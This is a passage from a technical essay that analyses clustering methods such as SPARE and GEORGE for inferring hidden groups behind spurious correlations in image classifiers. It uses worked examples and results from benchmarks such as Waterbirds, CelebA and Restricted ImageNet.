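With λ = 1, every cluster in a class supplies the same number of examples on average. Yang and colleagues used λ = 1 when the silhouette score was at least 0.9, and 2 or 3 when it was lower, but their rule doesn't determine which of those two to use. A cluster of size N receives a total share of the draws proportional to N^(1−λ), so setting λ to 2 or 3 strongly favours small clusters. If the waterbird clusters matched the true groups exactly, λ = 3 would draw waterbirds on land about 356 times as often as waterbirds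 on water. Yang and colleagues used λ = 3 on Waterbirds, which makes more sense if the small clusters also contained many majority images.

Because the first network trains only briefly, the whole procedure took 1 hour 16 minutes on Waterbirds, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for ordinary training. Clustering took less than a tenth of a second.

### Outputs compared with embeddings

On Waterbirds, the last layer of a ResNet-50 reduces the embedding's 2,048 numbers to two, one for each class, and removes any variation that doesn't affect them. This can help k-means a great deal. In the earlier example, 950 waterbirds are on water and 50 are on land, with the two groups' centres 4 units apart. If pose also varied along one direction with a standard deviation of 5, splitting the birds in half by pose would reduce the squared error about 20 times as much as separating the backgrounds. If pose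 doesn't affect the classifier's outputs, clustering those outputs avoids this problem.

Clustering the outputs also directs the search toward attributes that affect predictions. An attribute can be prominent in the embedding without affecting the classifier's predictions, and finding such an attribute would not help.

However, SPARE differs less from GEORGE than it first appears. With two classes, GEORGE's loss component is just the difference between the outputs, shifted and rescaled, so on Waterbirds the two methods cluster nearly the same quantity at different times. On CelebA, SPARE clusters the embedding rather than the outputs, contrary to its own description, because Yang and colleagues found that this improved worst-group accuracy more. They speculate that a more complex dataset needs more dimensions. The CelebA result therefore supports clustering early but not clustering outputs.

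### What if the core and spurious features overlap?

Yang and colleagues introduce orthogonality as an assumption made without loss of generality. A short calculation suggests that it does matter. The calculation is an illustration with a linear model, not a result about trained networks. Let

$$x = y\,u + a\,s + \text{noise}$$

where y = ±1 is the class, a = ±1 is the spurious attribute, and u and s are the core and spurious vectors. Both values of y and of a are equally common, and r is the correlation between y and a. If they agree in 95% of examples, r = 0.9. The early linear model points along the average of label times input, which is u + r·s. Apart from noise, its output is then

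$$y\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 + r\,u\cdot s) \;+\; a\,(u\cdot s + r\lVert s\rVert^2)$$

Within a class, y is fixed, so the gap between the two groups is

$$2\,(u\cdot s + r\lVert s\rVert^2)$$

When the vectors are orthogonal, u·s = 0 and the gap is 2r‖s‖², as in SPARE's theory. If both vectors have length 1 and r = 0.9, the gap is 1.8. It widens to 2.8 if the vectors partly align (u·s = 0.5), shrinks to 0.8 if they partly oppose each other (u·s = −0.5), and vanishes at u·s = −0.9.

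Exact cancellation at a cosine of −0.9 requires the vectors to be nearly opposite, about 154° apart. A weaker spurious feature cancels at a smaller angle. If s is half as long as u, the gap disappears at about 117°.

When the gap vanishes, the model's output doesn't depend on the spurious attribute, so there is no bias for SPARE to find at that point. If the noise is equally large in every direction, further training of the linear model doesn't introduce a bias either. But a network could start to use the attribute later, once it has become nonlinear, and SPARE would miss the bias because it had already done its clustering.

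Overlap can also produce a gap when the attribute is uncorrelated with the class (r = 0). If u·s = 0.5, for example, the gap is 1. SPARE could then split the class by an attribute that isn't spurious in the training data.

A different complication is that the core feature may be clearer in some images than in others. Suppose the vectors are orthogonal again but the core vector's strength is m, which averages 1 and varies from image to image with a standard deviation of τ. The outputs in class +1 are then

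$$m\lVert u\rVert^2 \pm r\lVert s\rVert^2$$

and each group has a spread of τ‖u‖². With both lengths equal to 1, r = 0.9 and τ = 0.3, the gap is six times the spread, and the groups separate easily. If the core vector is twice as long, the gap is only 1.5 times the spread and they overlap heavily. A rather unclear waterbird on water (m = 0.7) and a clear one on land (m = 1.15) both get an output of 3.7.

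Those two images still differ along s in the full vector x. The output loses this difference because it sums the evidence from the bird and the background. Compressing to the output therefore helps when the classifier ignores the main nuisance variation, and hurts when that variation is in the core feature.

### Results on the benchmarks

Yang and colleagues used a harder Colored MNIST than the one described earlier. It has five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of the training images in a class share one colour. They report the following worst-group accuracies:

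| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | SPARE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 76.4% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 76.2% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 54.9% | 90.3% | 88.9% |

SPARE's lead over GEORGE is largest on CelebA, at 35.4 points, although its average accuracy there is lower (91.1%, compared with GEORGE's 94.6%). Yang and colleagues also measured how closely the inferred groups on CelebA matched each annotated attribute. SPARE's groups matched gender best, while those from Just Train Twice mostly matched hair colour, which is the class.

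SPARE beats group DRO with the true groups on all three datasets. SPARE's resampling must account for part of its advantage, since no clustering matches the groups better than the true labels do. On Waterbirds, though, most of its lead over GEORGE remains when group DRO trains on SPARE's clusters.

The comparison with GEORGE is also uneven, because SPARE used group labels for the validation images and GEORGE does not. To choose the epoch for clustering, Yang and colleagues clustered the validation set and kept the epoch at which the lowest recall of any true group was highest. They considered only the first one or two epochs, so the labels had very little influence on the choice and seem unlikely to explain a lead of 15 or 35 points. Still, the benchmark results don't show how well SPARE performs without any group labels.

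### Restricted ImageNet

A study of Restricted ImageNet comes closer to that situation. The dataset sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, frog and insect, and has no known spurious attribute or group labels. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and clustered its outputs at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, one of the two insect clusters consisted largely of insects on green leaves, and the network was misclassifying many frogs as insects. The clusters formed later than on Waterbirds, where the network had already trained on ImageNet.

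They then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand to check the result. SPARE recovered 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE. After retraining, accuracy on minority frogs was 92.3% with SPARE and 80.8% with both ERM and GEORGE. For minority insects it was 92.9% with SPARE, 91.7% with ERM and 89.4% with GEORGE. The frog percentages would fit a test group of only 26 images, of which SPARE got 24 right and ERM 21, so the improvement on frogs may come from just three images.

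This is good evidence that early clusters can lead a person to a spurious attribute nobody had listed. But the cluster sizes and accuracies also show how much the person contributed. In all nine classes, SPARE found one cluster that the network classified with 99% or 100% accuracy and another that it classified with between 9% and 64% accuracy. The split therefore separates images the network has already learned from those it hasn't, whether or not a spurious attribute is responsible. For frogs, the poorly classified cluster was the larger one (2,322 images against 1,578), so resampling by inverse cluster size would favour the frogs the network already classified well. The gain on minority frogs may instead have come from rebalancing the insects, which would weaken the link between leaves and the insect class.

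In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) use almost the same clustering step, but to improve accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. They cluster a network's outputs early in training on ordinary image datasets such as CIFAR-10, then show the network more of the examples it did not learn quickly. Features that a network learns quickly can be useful, so an early cluster by itself is not a sign of a spurious correlation.

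### When the spurious feature is not learned early

SPARE's main vulnerability is a spurious attribute that the network learns slowly. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, a group that includes two of SPARE's creators, built a dataset called SpuCoSun to test this. It has four classes and sixteen groups, and comes in two versions. In one, the spurious feature varies little and the network learns it fast. In the other it varies more and the network learns it later, though still before the core feature. The worst-group accuracies were:

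| Method | Fast spurious feature | Slow spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

With the fast feature, SPARE did about as well as balancing the true groups. With the slow feature, it fell 7.7 points behind that baseline, even though the slow feature was, if anything, easier to correct using the true group labels. SPARE still more than doubled ERM's accuracy, so it remained useful when the feature was learned late. Joshi and colleagues tuned every method with group-labelled validation data, and SPARE's gap would probably be larger without it.

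*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) gives a more extreme case. It uses *staircase functions*, which add up products of increasing length (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on) and take the sign of the total. Networks learn these one step at a time. When the core and spurious features were staircases with 14 and 7 steps, respectively, a network learned both at the same time, so there was no early period when it had learned only the spurious one. The paper shows that methods such as Just Train Twice can then fail completely. SPARE needs only a gap between the groups, so it might tolerate more of this overlap, but learning the core feature would also add variation to the output.

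Qiu and colleagues also found that networks keep the spurious feature in their internal representation even after learning the core feature well. An embedding taken late in training may therefore still contain an attribute that has little effect on the output any more.

Kumar (2026) argues in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that methods like SPARE usually need group-labelled validation data to find the right early epoch, and proposes using a signal from a fully trained network instead. Kumar reasons that such a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions individually, so its predictions on the exceptions should be fragile. When Kumar blurred the Waterbirds training images, the predicted class changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but for only 3.5% of waterbirds on water and 7.3% of landbirds on land.

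Among the waterbirds, that means about half of the images whose prediction changed were on land, a much higher precision than the 0.19 that GEORGE guaranteed, though with lower recall. Balancing the resulting groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the true groups. Kumar ran the experiment once, on one dataset, with one blur size and no direct comparison with SPARE. The result shows that a converged network can still respond differently to the groups when its ordinary training loss no longer differs between them, but not that blurring finds the groups better than clustering early.

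## When is a spurious attribute entangled, and when does clustering miss it?

GEORGE and SPARE both assume that the groups form clusters in the quantity they cluster. Researchers often defend this assumption with evidence for a weaker one, such as that a classifier trained on the embedding can recognise the background. The usual tool here is a *probe*, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's embeddings, using labels for the attribute, while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe draws one flat boundary, and a nonlinear probe can draw a curved one. An attribute can have any of the following properties in an embedding:

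| Property | What has to succeed | Uses attribute labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Some function of the embedding, however complicated, beats chance | Not a practical test |
| Decodable | A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network | Yes |
| Linearly separable | A linear probe | Yes |
| Cluster-separable | A clustering method | No |

A linearly separable attribute is also decodable, and a decodable attribute is present. A cluster-separable attribute is decodable too, because we can assign an attribute value to each pure cluster and classify new points by their nearest cluster. But neither linear separability nor cluster-separability implies the other. A probe uses labels to find a specific difference, whereas a clustering method returns whichever division scores best on its own criterion. Two small examples show how much the two properties can differ.

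### A separable attribute that clustering misses

Suppose the background shifts the embeddings of waterbirds along a single direction. In that direction, the 95% of waterbirds on water follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the 5% on land follow the same distribution centred at 4. A boundary at 2 puts only 2.3% of each group on the wrong side, so the groups are linearly separable for most purposes.

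k-means with two clusters does not keep that boundary, even if it starts there. Its boundary has to lie halfway between the two cluster means. With a boundary at 2, the means are −0.05 and 3.54, and the halfway point is 1.74. Moving the boundary to 1.74 brings more birds on water into the upper cluster, which lowers that cluster's mean and moves the boundary down again. The process stops at about 0.61, with means of −0.45 and 1.67. The upper cluster then holds 31% of the class. It contains practically every bird on land, but its precision is only 0.16.

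This is the same tendency toward even-sized clusters that made k-means cut a large group in half in the earlier example. The best boundary is a compromise between halving the large group and isolating the small one.

Now let the birds also vary in pose, along a second direction that has nothing to do with the background, and let pose follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Dividing the class at 0.61 along the background direction reduces the average squared distance to the cluster mean by 0.965. Dividing it in half by pose reduces the same quantity by

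$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,\tau^2 \approx 0.637\,\tau^2$$

so pose gives the better split once τ exceeds about 1.23. Both clusters then contain 5% birds on land, just like the whole class. (k-means can also choose a slanted boundary, so the change from one split to the other need not be abrupt.)

The threshold is below the standard deviation along the background direction, which is 1.33 including the gap between the groups. Clustering can therefore split the data by pose even when pose varies less than the background, because a bell curve is easier to cut into two compact halves than a lopsided distribution with a small bump on one side.

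This makes whitening the embedding before k-means look doubtful as a remedy. *Whitening* rescales the embedding so that the variance is the same in every direction. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found that a few directions account for much of the variance in the embeddings of standard networks, and that ordinary linear classifiers rely mainly on those directions. Whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. In the example, however, it would make k-means split by pose, however little pose varied originally, because with both variances equal to 1, the pose split removes 0.64 of variance and the background split only 0.55.

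### What a Gaussian mixture would do better

A Gaussian mixture estimates the size of each cloud, and with enough data it would recover both bell curves. Assigning each bird to its more probable cloud puts the boundary at 2.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.90. Bell-shaped variation in pose doesn't hurt the clustering, because the mixture can fit a cloud of any length.

Pose could also have two humps, though, because some birds face left and others right. Suppose that half the birds are centred at −2 and half at +2 along the pose direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class now consists of four clouds, two large and two small. A mixture with only two clouds fits the data better if it separates left from right. Compared with the true distribution, that solution loses about 0.11 in average log-likelihood, while separating the backgrounds loses about 0.17. The results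 for the small group are:

| Division of the class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 2, chosen with labels | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| k-means, background variation only | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| k-means, wide bell-shaped pose | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian mixture, bell-shaped pose | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Two-cloud Gaussian mixture, two-humped pose | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Fitting four clusters, one per cloud, would solve the problem, which is one argument for using more clusters than groups, as GEORGE does. But each further two-way difference doubles the number of clouds. With three such differences besides the spurious attribute, there would be sixteen clouds, and the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set would be split among eight of them, an average of seven per cloud.

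### An inseparable attribute that clustering finds

For the opposite case, suppose a class forms four tight clouds of equal size, centred at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the attribute is the sign of the product of the two coordinates. The attribute is then +1 in the clouds at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 in the other two.

Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, gets only 50% accuracy here because the pattern is so symmetrical that the best weights are zero. The best any straight line can do is 75%, by separating one corner from the rest. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the coordinates classifies every point correctly.

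Two clusters are as useless as the linear probe, because k-means joins neighbouring corners and every neighbouring pair contains one corner of each kind. Joining opposite corners would put both cluster means at the origin, which would not reduce the squared error. With four clusters, each corner gets its own cluster, and all four are pure. This remains true if the two −1 corners each hold only 2.5% of the class, provided that the clouds are tight (a standard deviation of 0.2 is small enough).

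Each value of the attribute now occupies two clusters, which doesn't hinder group DRO as long as no cluster mixes the groups. A person inspecting the clusters might not notice that opposite corners share a value of the attribute, but the second classifier doesn't depend on anyone noticing this.

Clustering can still work when the spurious attribute is encoded nonlinearly. The embeddings for each attribute value must form compact clumps with space between them, and the method needs enough clusters to cover the clumps.

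### What probes find in trained networks

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two standard image networks on artificial pictures of shapes with different colours and textures, using one of these features as the label. They then fitted linear probes for all of the features. Features unrelated to the label were harder to decode than before training, but the probes still beat chance.

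In another experiment, two features predicted the label equally well, and the trained networks represented mainly one of them. When colour and shape always went together, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was less decodable than before training. The networks favoured the feature that had been easier to decode before training. When a feature matched the label only part of the time, its decodability hardly depended on how strong the correlation was until it became quite high. A spurious attribute that is harder to compute than the core feature, or only loosely tied to the class, may therefore be only weakly represented in the embeddings.

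A feature can be hard to find by clustering even when a network computes it perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network made no errors on new data for either feature. Its outputs are a linear function of its last hidden layer, so both features are linearly separable in that layer.

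The easy feature still accounted for far more of the layer's variance. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly, and the hard feature made no visible difference. Clustering the embedding after reducing it to those two directions would therefore miss the hard feature completely. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the difference in variance but did not remove it. This network was trained to output both features, whereas a bird classifier is not trained to output the background, so the experiment doesn't quite match the situation GEORGE faces. But it clearly shows that a feature in a real network can be linearly separable without being cluster-separable, at least by the obvious method of reducing the embedding and then clustering it.

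Spurious attributes in the usual benchmarks tend to be easy to separate from the core features, which should help clustering, but there is less direct evidence for this than the literature sometimes implies. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), which uses linear probes to look for spurious correlations, relies on the claim that spurious and core features tend to be linearly separable in a network's final layer. The claim comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which compared two networks on pictures of birds against plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on Waterbirds did about as well as one trained only on such pictures, so the spurious background had not kept it from learning about birds. The results were similar when the task was to predict the background.

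Both experiments concern the feature the network was learning to predict. They don't measure how well a probe could read the background from a *bird* classifier's embedding, which is what matters for finding hidden groups.

In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) took networks trained in the ordinary way and fitted only a new last layer, using examples with balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and from 49.7% to 88.3% on CelebA. The core feature was therefore already largely linearly separable, even in the groups where the original classifier did badly.

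They also ran k-means on CelebA embeddings and measured *purity*, the share of images that match the most common value in their cluster. With 4 clusters, purity was 96.5% for gender, the spurious attribute, and 95.6% for hair colour, the class. With 16 clusters, it was 97.8% and 97.0%. The clusters therefore matched gender slightly more closely than hair colour. Park and colleagues report a similar result for Waterbirds, where images in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings separate mainly by background rather than by type of bird. Such plots can exaggerate gaps, but the two results suggest that training does not always push the classes further apart than the values of a strong spurious attribute.

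However, high purity over a whole dataset is weak evidence that clustering has separated out a rare group. Blond men are about 1% of CelebA, so if they all landed in clusters made up mostly of women, gender purity would fall by only about one percentage point. With 16 clusters, 2.2% of images don't match their cluster's majority gender, and those could include all the blond men. Le and colleagues also clustered the classes together, whereas GEORGE clusters each class separately. GEORGE improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA only modestly.

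The spurious attribute also need not lie in the directions of greatest variance. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another and the spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never". Whitening moved the classifier away from the high-variance directions, as it had on the image datasets, but worst-group accuracy did not change significantly. They suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature, meaning one carried by the high-variance directions. If so, a clustering method that follows variance would probably find groups unrelated to negation.

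### Attributes without a gap

Some attributes, such as a person's age or the amount of water in a photograph, vary continuously and have no natural division into two values. An annotator has to choose a cut-off, and a clustering method also splits the data at some point, but there is no reason for the two cut-offs to match.

Suppose the share of the background showing water is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across images of waterbirds, and that the classifier fails on images where it is below 0.1. With two clusters, k-means splits the images at 0.5. The cluster with less water contains all the failures, but they make up only a fifth of it. The silhouette score is about 0.63, which is fairly high even though the data contain no real clusters.

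Ten clusters would cut the range into tenths and isolate the failures. But the distribution of photographs has no distinctive feature at 0.1, so the boundary falls there only because ten happens to be the right number of clusters. The classifier's loss shows where the failures begin. For graded attributes, this gives the loss component an advantage over the full embedding, as long as the classifier also fails on these images during training.

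### When the variation within a class shrinks

Clustering within a class depends on the differences that remain there, and long training reduces them. *Neural collapse* is the tendency of the last-layer embeddings of each class to converge toward a single point after the network has fit all its training data. Papyan and colleagues discovered it in 2020. The usual measure is

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

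where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † denotes a pseudo-inverse (a form of division for matrices). In one dimension this is proportional to the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. Under neural collapse it goes to zero.

Shrinking all the distances within a class equally does not harm GEORGE's clustering. If every distance becomes a hundred times smaller, k-means makes the same assignments and the silhouette score stays the same. The clustering gets worse when the difference between the groups shrinks faster than the rest of the variation in the class.

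In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested how much structure survives neural collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane and dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until neural collapse set in. They then reduced each pair's embeddings to two dimensions and used k-means to split them into two clusters. A linear classifier trained on the resulting ten clusters recognised the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as the same network trained on all ten labels. The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

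The embeddings formed clusters matching the original classes early in training and collapsed toward the five labels later. This fits SPARE's reasons for clustering early, although the late clusters were still good enough to recover the original classes.

But airplanes and dogs look very different. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used the official broad categories of CIFAR-100, which group similar things, the separation was less consistent. Bicycles were mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, but buses, pickup trucks and trains lay apart from the bicycles and motorcycles. The effect appeared in the ResNet and DenseNet families of networks but not in VGG, and some training settings produced it more strongly than others.

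They also prove that a network with one hidden layer keeps two clusters with the same label apart. The theorem requires the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the cube of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is well over a billion dimensions, so the proof shows that the effect is possible but is not much of a guide to image datasets.

Some training methods encourage collapse more directly. *Supervised contrastive learning* trains an embedding by pulling examples of the same class together and pushing examples of different classes apart, and its loss is lowest when each class is reduced to a single point. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that the mechanism behind this *class collapse* is not fully understood.

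Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured how much information about finer classes is lost when training uses only broad labels. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with supervised contrastive learning, using only the labels "animal" and "vehicle", and another with a contrastive method that uses no labels. A linear probe for the ten original classes reached 51.8% accuracy on the first network and 77.6% on the second. Knowing only whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle would give 20%, so the supervised network lost much of the finer information, but far from all of it. On handwritten digits grouped into two broad classes, the loss was much smaller (95.4% against 98.4%).

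Chen and colleagues also explain why spreading a class out is not enough to make its groups cluster. If the network is flexible enough, swapping the embeddings of any two images of the same class doesn't change the loss. The loss is therefore no lower when waterbirds on land are next to each other. The same is true of the ordinary classification loss that GEORGE and SPARE use in their first stage. If groups cluster, it is because similar inputs tend to get similar embeddings, which depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

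Their theory replaces the amount of spread with a ratio:

$$\frac{\sigma_f(z)}{s_f(y)}$$

The ratio is the average distance of a group's embeddings from the group's centre, divided by the average distance of the class's embeddings from the class's centre. A small ratio means tight groups within a spread-out class. It reached 1.94 with supervised contrastive learning, compared with at most 1.05 when Chen and colleagues modified the loss to spread each class out. But the ratio is not very sensitive to rare groups. In the example with bell curves at 0 and 4, it is about 0.83 for both groups, even though they barely overlap.

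A tendency to collapse also doesn't determine how well clustering will work on a given dataset. Chen and colleagues scored recovered groups with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. On Waterbirds, embeddings from supervised contrastive learning scored 47.1, worse than GEORGE's 56.3. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs, the supervised contrastive embeddings scored 92.5 and GEORGE scored 74.0. The attribute in ISIC is whether a brightly coloured patch is stuck to the patient's skin, and in the version that Le and colleagues describe, 47% of the benign images have one. An attribute that is easy to see and divides a class nearly in half is about the easiest kind for clustering to find.

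### Does a performance gap make groups separable?

Sohoni and colleagues give a more general reason to expect clustering to work. If two groups of a class had the same distribution in the embedding, the classifier would perform equally well on both, because its prediction depends only on the embedding. So if it performs worse on one group, that group must lie further toward the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the groups must be separable to some degree.

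They make this concrete by simply dividing a class into the examples that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and that training accuracy is x on the first and y on the second, with x > y. The first group's share of the correct examples and the second group's share of the incorrect ones are then

$$\frac{x}{x+y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-y}{2-x-y}$$

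Both are above one half. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, they are 60% and 80%. If the accuracies were 1 and 0, the decision boundary would separate the groups perfectly, whatever their sizes.

Hidden groups are usually not the same size, and this changes the picture. Let π be the second group's share of the class. Its share of the incorrect examples becomes

$$\frac{\pi(1-y)}{\pi(1-y) + (1-\pi)(1-x)}$$

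If 50 of 1,000 waterbirds are on land and the accuracies stay the same, the classifier gets 20 of the birds on land wrong and 95 of those on water. Birds on land then make up 17% of the incorrect examples (precision), rather than 80%, and the incorrect examples include 40% of the birds on land (recall). The other 30 birds on land make up about 3% of the 885 correct examples.

The error rate on land is four times the error rate on water, so the odds that a bird is on land rise from 1 to 19 overall to 4 to 19 among the misclassified birds. For precision to exceed one half, the error rate on land would have to be more than 19 times the rate on water. If accuracy on water were 99%, accuracy on land would have to be below 81%.

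Strong regularization can produce gaps of that kind. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the strongly regularized network misclassified 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land during training. Its 97.6% average training accuracy implies about 115 mistakes in total, so at least 31% of the waterbirds it misclassified were on land. The true share was probably much higher, since many of the other mistakes were presumably landbirds on water.

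Groups can also be separable "to some degree" without being separable by clustering. Suppose the distances from the decision boundary follow a bell curve in each group, with the same standard deviation. Accuracies of 90% and 60% then put the groups' centres 1.28 and 0.25 standard deviations from the boundary, so the centres are only about one standard deviation apart. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so a histogram of this class would show no sign of two groups. k-means would cut the hump in the middle, as it would any single hump, and get two clusters that are each 70% pure.

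The argument also applies to every group with low accuracy, whatever the reason. Suppose most of the 95 misclassified birds on water are partly hidden by reeds. The model then has low accuracy on hidden birds too, so by the same reasoning they are separable from the rest. Dividing by errors gives a cluster of mostly hidden birds, with 20 birds on land mixed in. If the hidden birds are inherently hard to recognise, upweighting that cluster in training will not help them much, and it may shift the focus of training away from the birds on land.

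A more serious problem is that the argument uses training accuracies, so the second formula becomes 0/0 when a network fits all its training data. The networks that Le and colleagues started from had about 99% training accuracy but still did badly on the worst groups at test time.

A simulation by Holstege and colleagues shows how this can happen. They generated 1,000 examples with a core feature, a strong spurious feature that disagreed with the class in about 10% of them, and many coordinates of pure noise. With enough noise coordinates, a linear classifier classified the majority by the spurious feature and fitted the exceptions using their individual noise, so it failed on new exceptions, whose noise was different. A performance gap on test images implies that the groups' test embeddings differ, but it doesn't guarantee that their training embeddings do, and GEORGE clusters the training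 embeddings.

A performance gap isn't necessary for separation either. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu point out that the merged classes in their experiments formed separate clusters even when the network performed equally well on both. So when a network has fit all its training data and its losses no longer distinguish the groups, the groups may still be separate in its full embedding. But clustering the full embedding means dealing with all the nuisance variation that the loss component would have removed.

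## What do experiments show when the attribute is mixed with other variation?

CelebA's photographs of faces contain far more nuisance variation than images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The roughly 163,000 training images vary in pose, age and setting, and the dataset records 40 attributes for each face. GEORGE's usual version performed far worse on CelebA than group DRO with the true groups, though the variety of the faces only partly explains the gap.

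### Blond men in CelebA

Sohoni and colleagues clustered the blond faces by the loss component alone, as they did on Waterbirds. Every run produced a cluster with a precision of at least 0.14 and a recall of at least 0.88 for blond men. The training set has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women. A cluster with the minimum precision and recall would hold about 1,220 men and 7,500 women, a third of the blond women. Men would be about two and a half times as common in that cluster as in the blond class overall. For waterbirds on land, the same ratio was nearly four.

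| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| GEORGE, loss component | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| GEORGE, BiT embeddings | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 89.3% | 92.8% |

With the loss component, GEORGE gained 13.4 points over ERM, about a quarter of what group DRO gained with the true groups. The clusters may explain little of even this gain, because GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with group DRO run on groups that contain no information about gender. Sohoni and colleagues used the two classes as the groups in one version of this baseline, and random subsets of each class with the same sizes as the true groups in another.

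A likely explanation is that all the group DRO runs used a much stronger penalty on large weights than the ERM baseline (0.1 instead of 0.0001). Treating the classes as groups also gives more weight to blond faces, which are only 15% of the data, but balancing the classes does not help by itself. When Yang and colleagues did only that, accuracy on the worst group was 46.1%, compared with 47.7% for ERM.

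Clustering by the loss component also groups other hard cases with the men, such as women with darkish blond hair or with most of their hair under a hat. Waterbirds has fewer such cases relative to its minority group, so this method works better there.

### General-purpose features and task-trained features

For the third row of the table, Sohoni and colleagues replaced the first network with BiT ("Big Transfer"), whose training on a very large collection of images had nothing to do with hair colour. They computed BiT's embedding of each face and clustered the embeddings with k-means, using all 2,048 numbers. One cluster now matched blond men with a precision of at least 0.93 and a recall of at least 0.68. At those minimums, it would hold about 940 men and 70 women. Among the non-blond faces, where men and women are nearly balanced, the clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy.

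The experiment changed both the network and the number of dimensions, so it doesn't establish that a hair-colour classifier discards gender while a general-purpose network keeps it. The task-trained version clustered a single number for each face, so its failure is weak evidence about the rest of that network's embedding. Other results suggest that the full embedding did contain information about gender. Le and colleagues' clusters of ordinary CelebA embeddings, described earlier, matched gender closely, and SPARE did well on CelebA with groups it inferred from a task-trained network after one epoch.

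More direct evidence comes from *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues. They trained a hair-colour classifier with ERM and used an image generator to make 50 pictures of male celebrities and 50 of female ones. They then fitted a linear boundary between the classifier's embeddings of the two sets, and scored each CelebA face by how far its embedding lay towards the female side. They divided the faces into men and women by fitting a two-component Gaussian mixture to these scores, then trained with group DRO using those groups. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1 points higher than GEORGE's on CelebA and 12.6 points higher on Waterbirds.

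Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute GEORGE's weakness to complex features that do not form well-defined clusters. Results from their own method suggest a narrower explanation, that GEORGE has no way to find the direction along which the groups separate. Once a hundred generated pictures are used to set that direction, the groups separate well enough for a simple mixture model. But this requires someone to suspect gender already, whereas GEORGE is meant for attributes nobody has thought of.

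BiT embeddings don't work well on every dataset either. Sohoni and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, undersampled MNIST and the skin-lesion dataset ISIC, BiT clusters matched the poorly performing groups less well than the task-trained network's clusters did, and the final classifiers were worse. The digit 8 in MNIST never formed its own cluster with BiT embeddings.

The pattern makes sense given what each network had to learn. A network trained to classify digits has to distinguish their strokes, while training on photographs rarely requires separating an 8 from a 6. On Waterbirds, a general embedding presumably also records the species, the pose and whether the trees are bamboo, so clusters may form around these differences instead of the one between land and water. In photographs of faces, the difference between men and women is about as prominent as any. General-purpose features therefore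 seem to work well for attributes that stand out in ordinary photographs, and task-trained features for attributes that affect the task. Someone who doesn't know the attribute can't tell which case applies, and using GEORGE's silhouette score to decide would have led to the wrong choice on CelebA.

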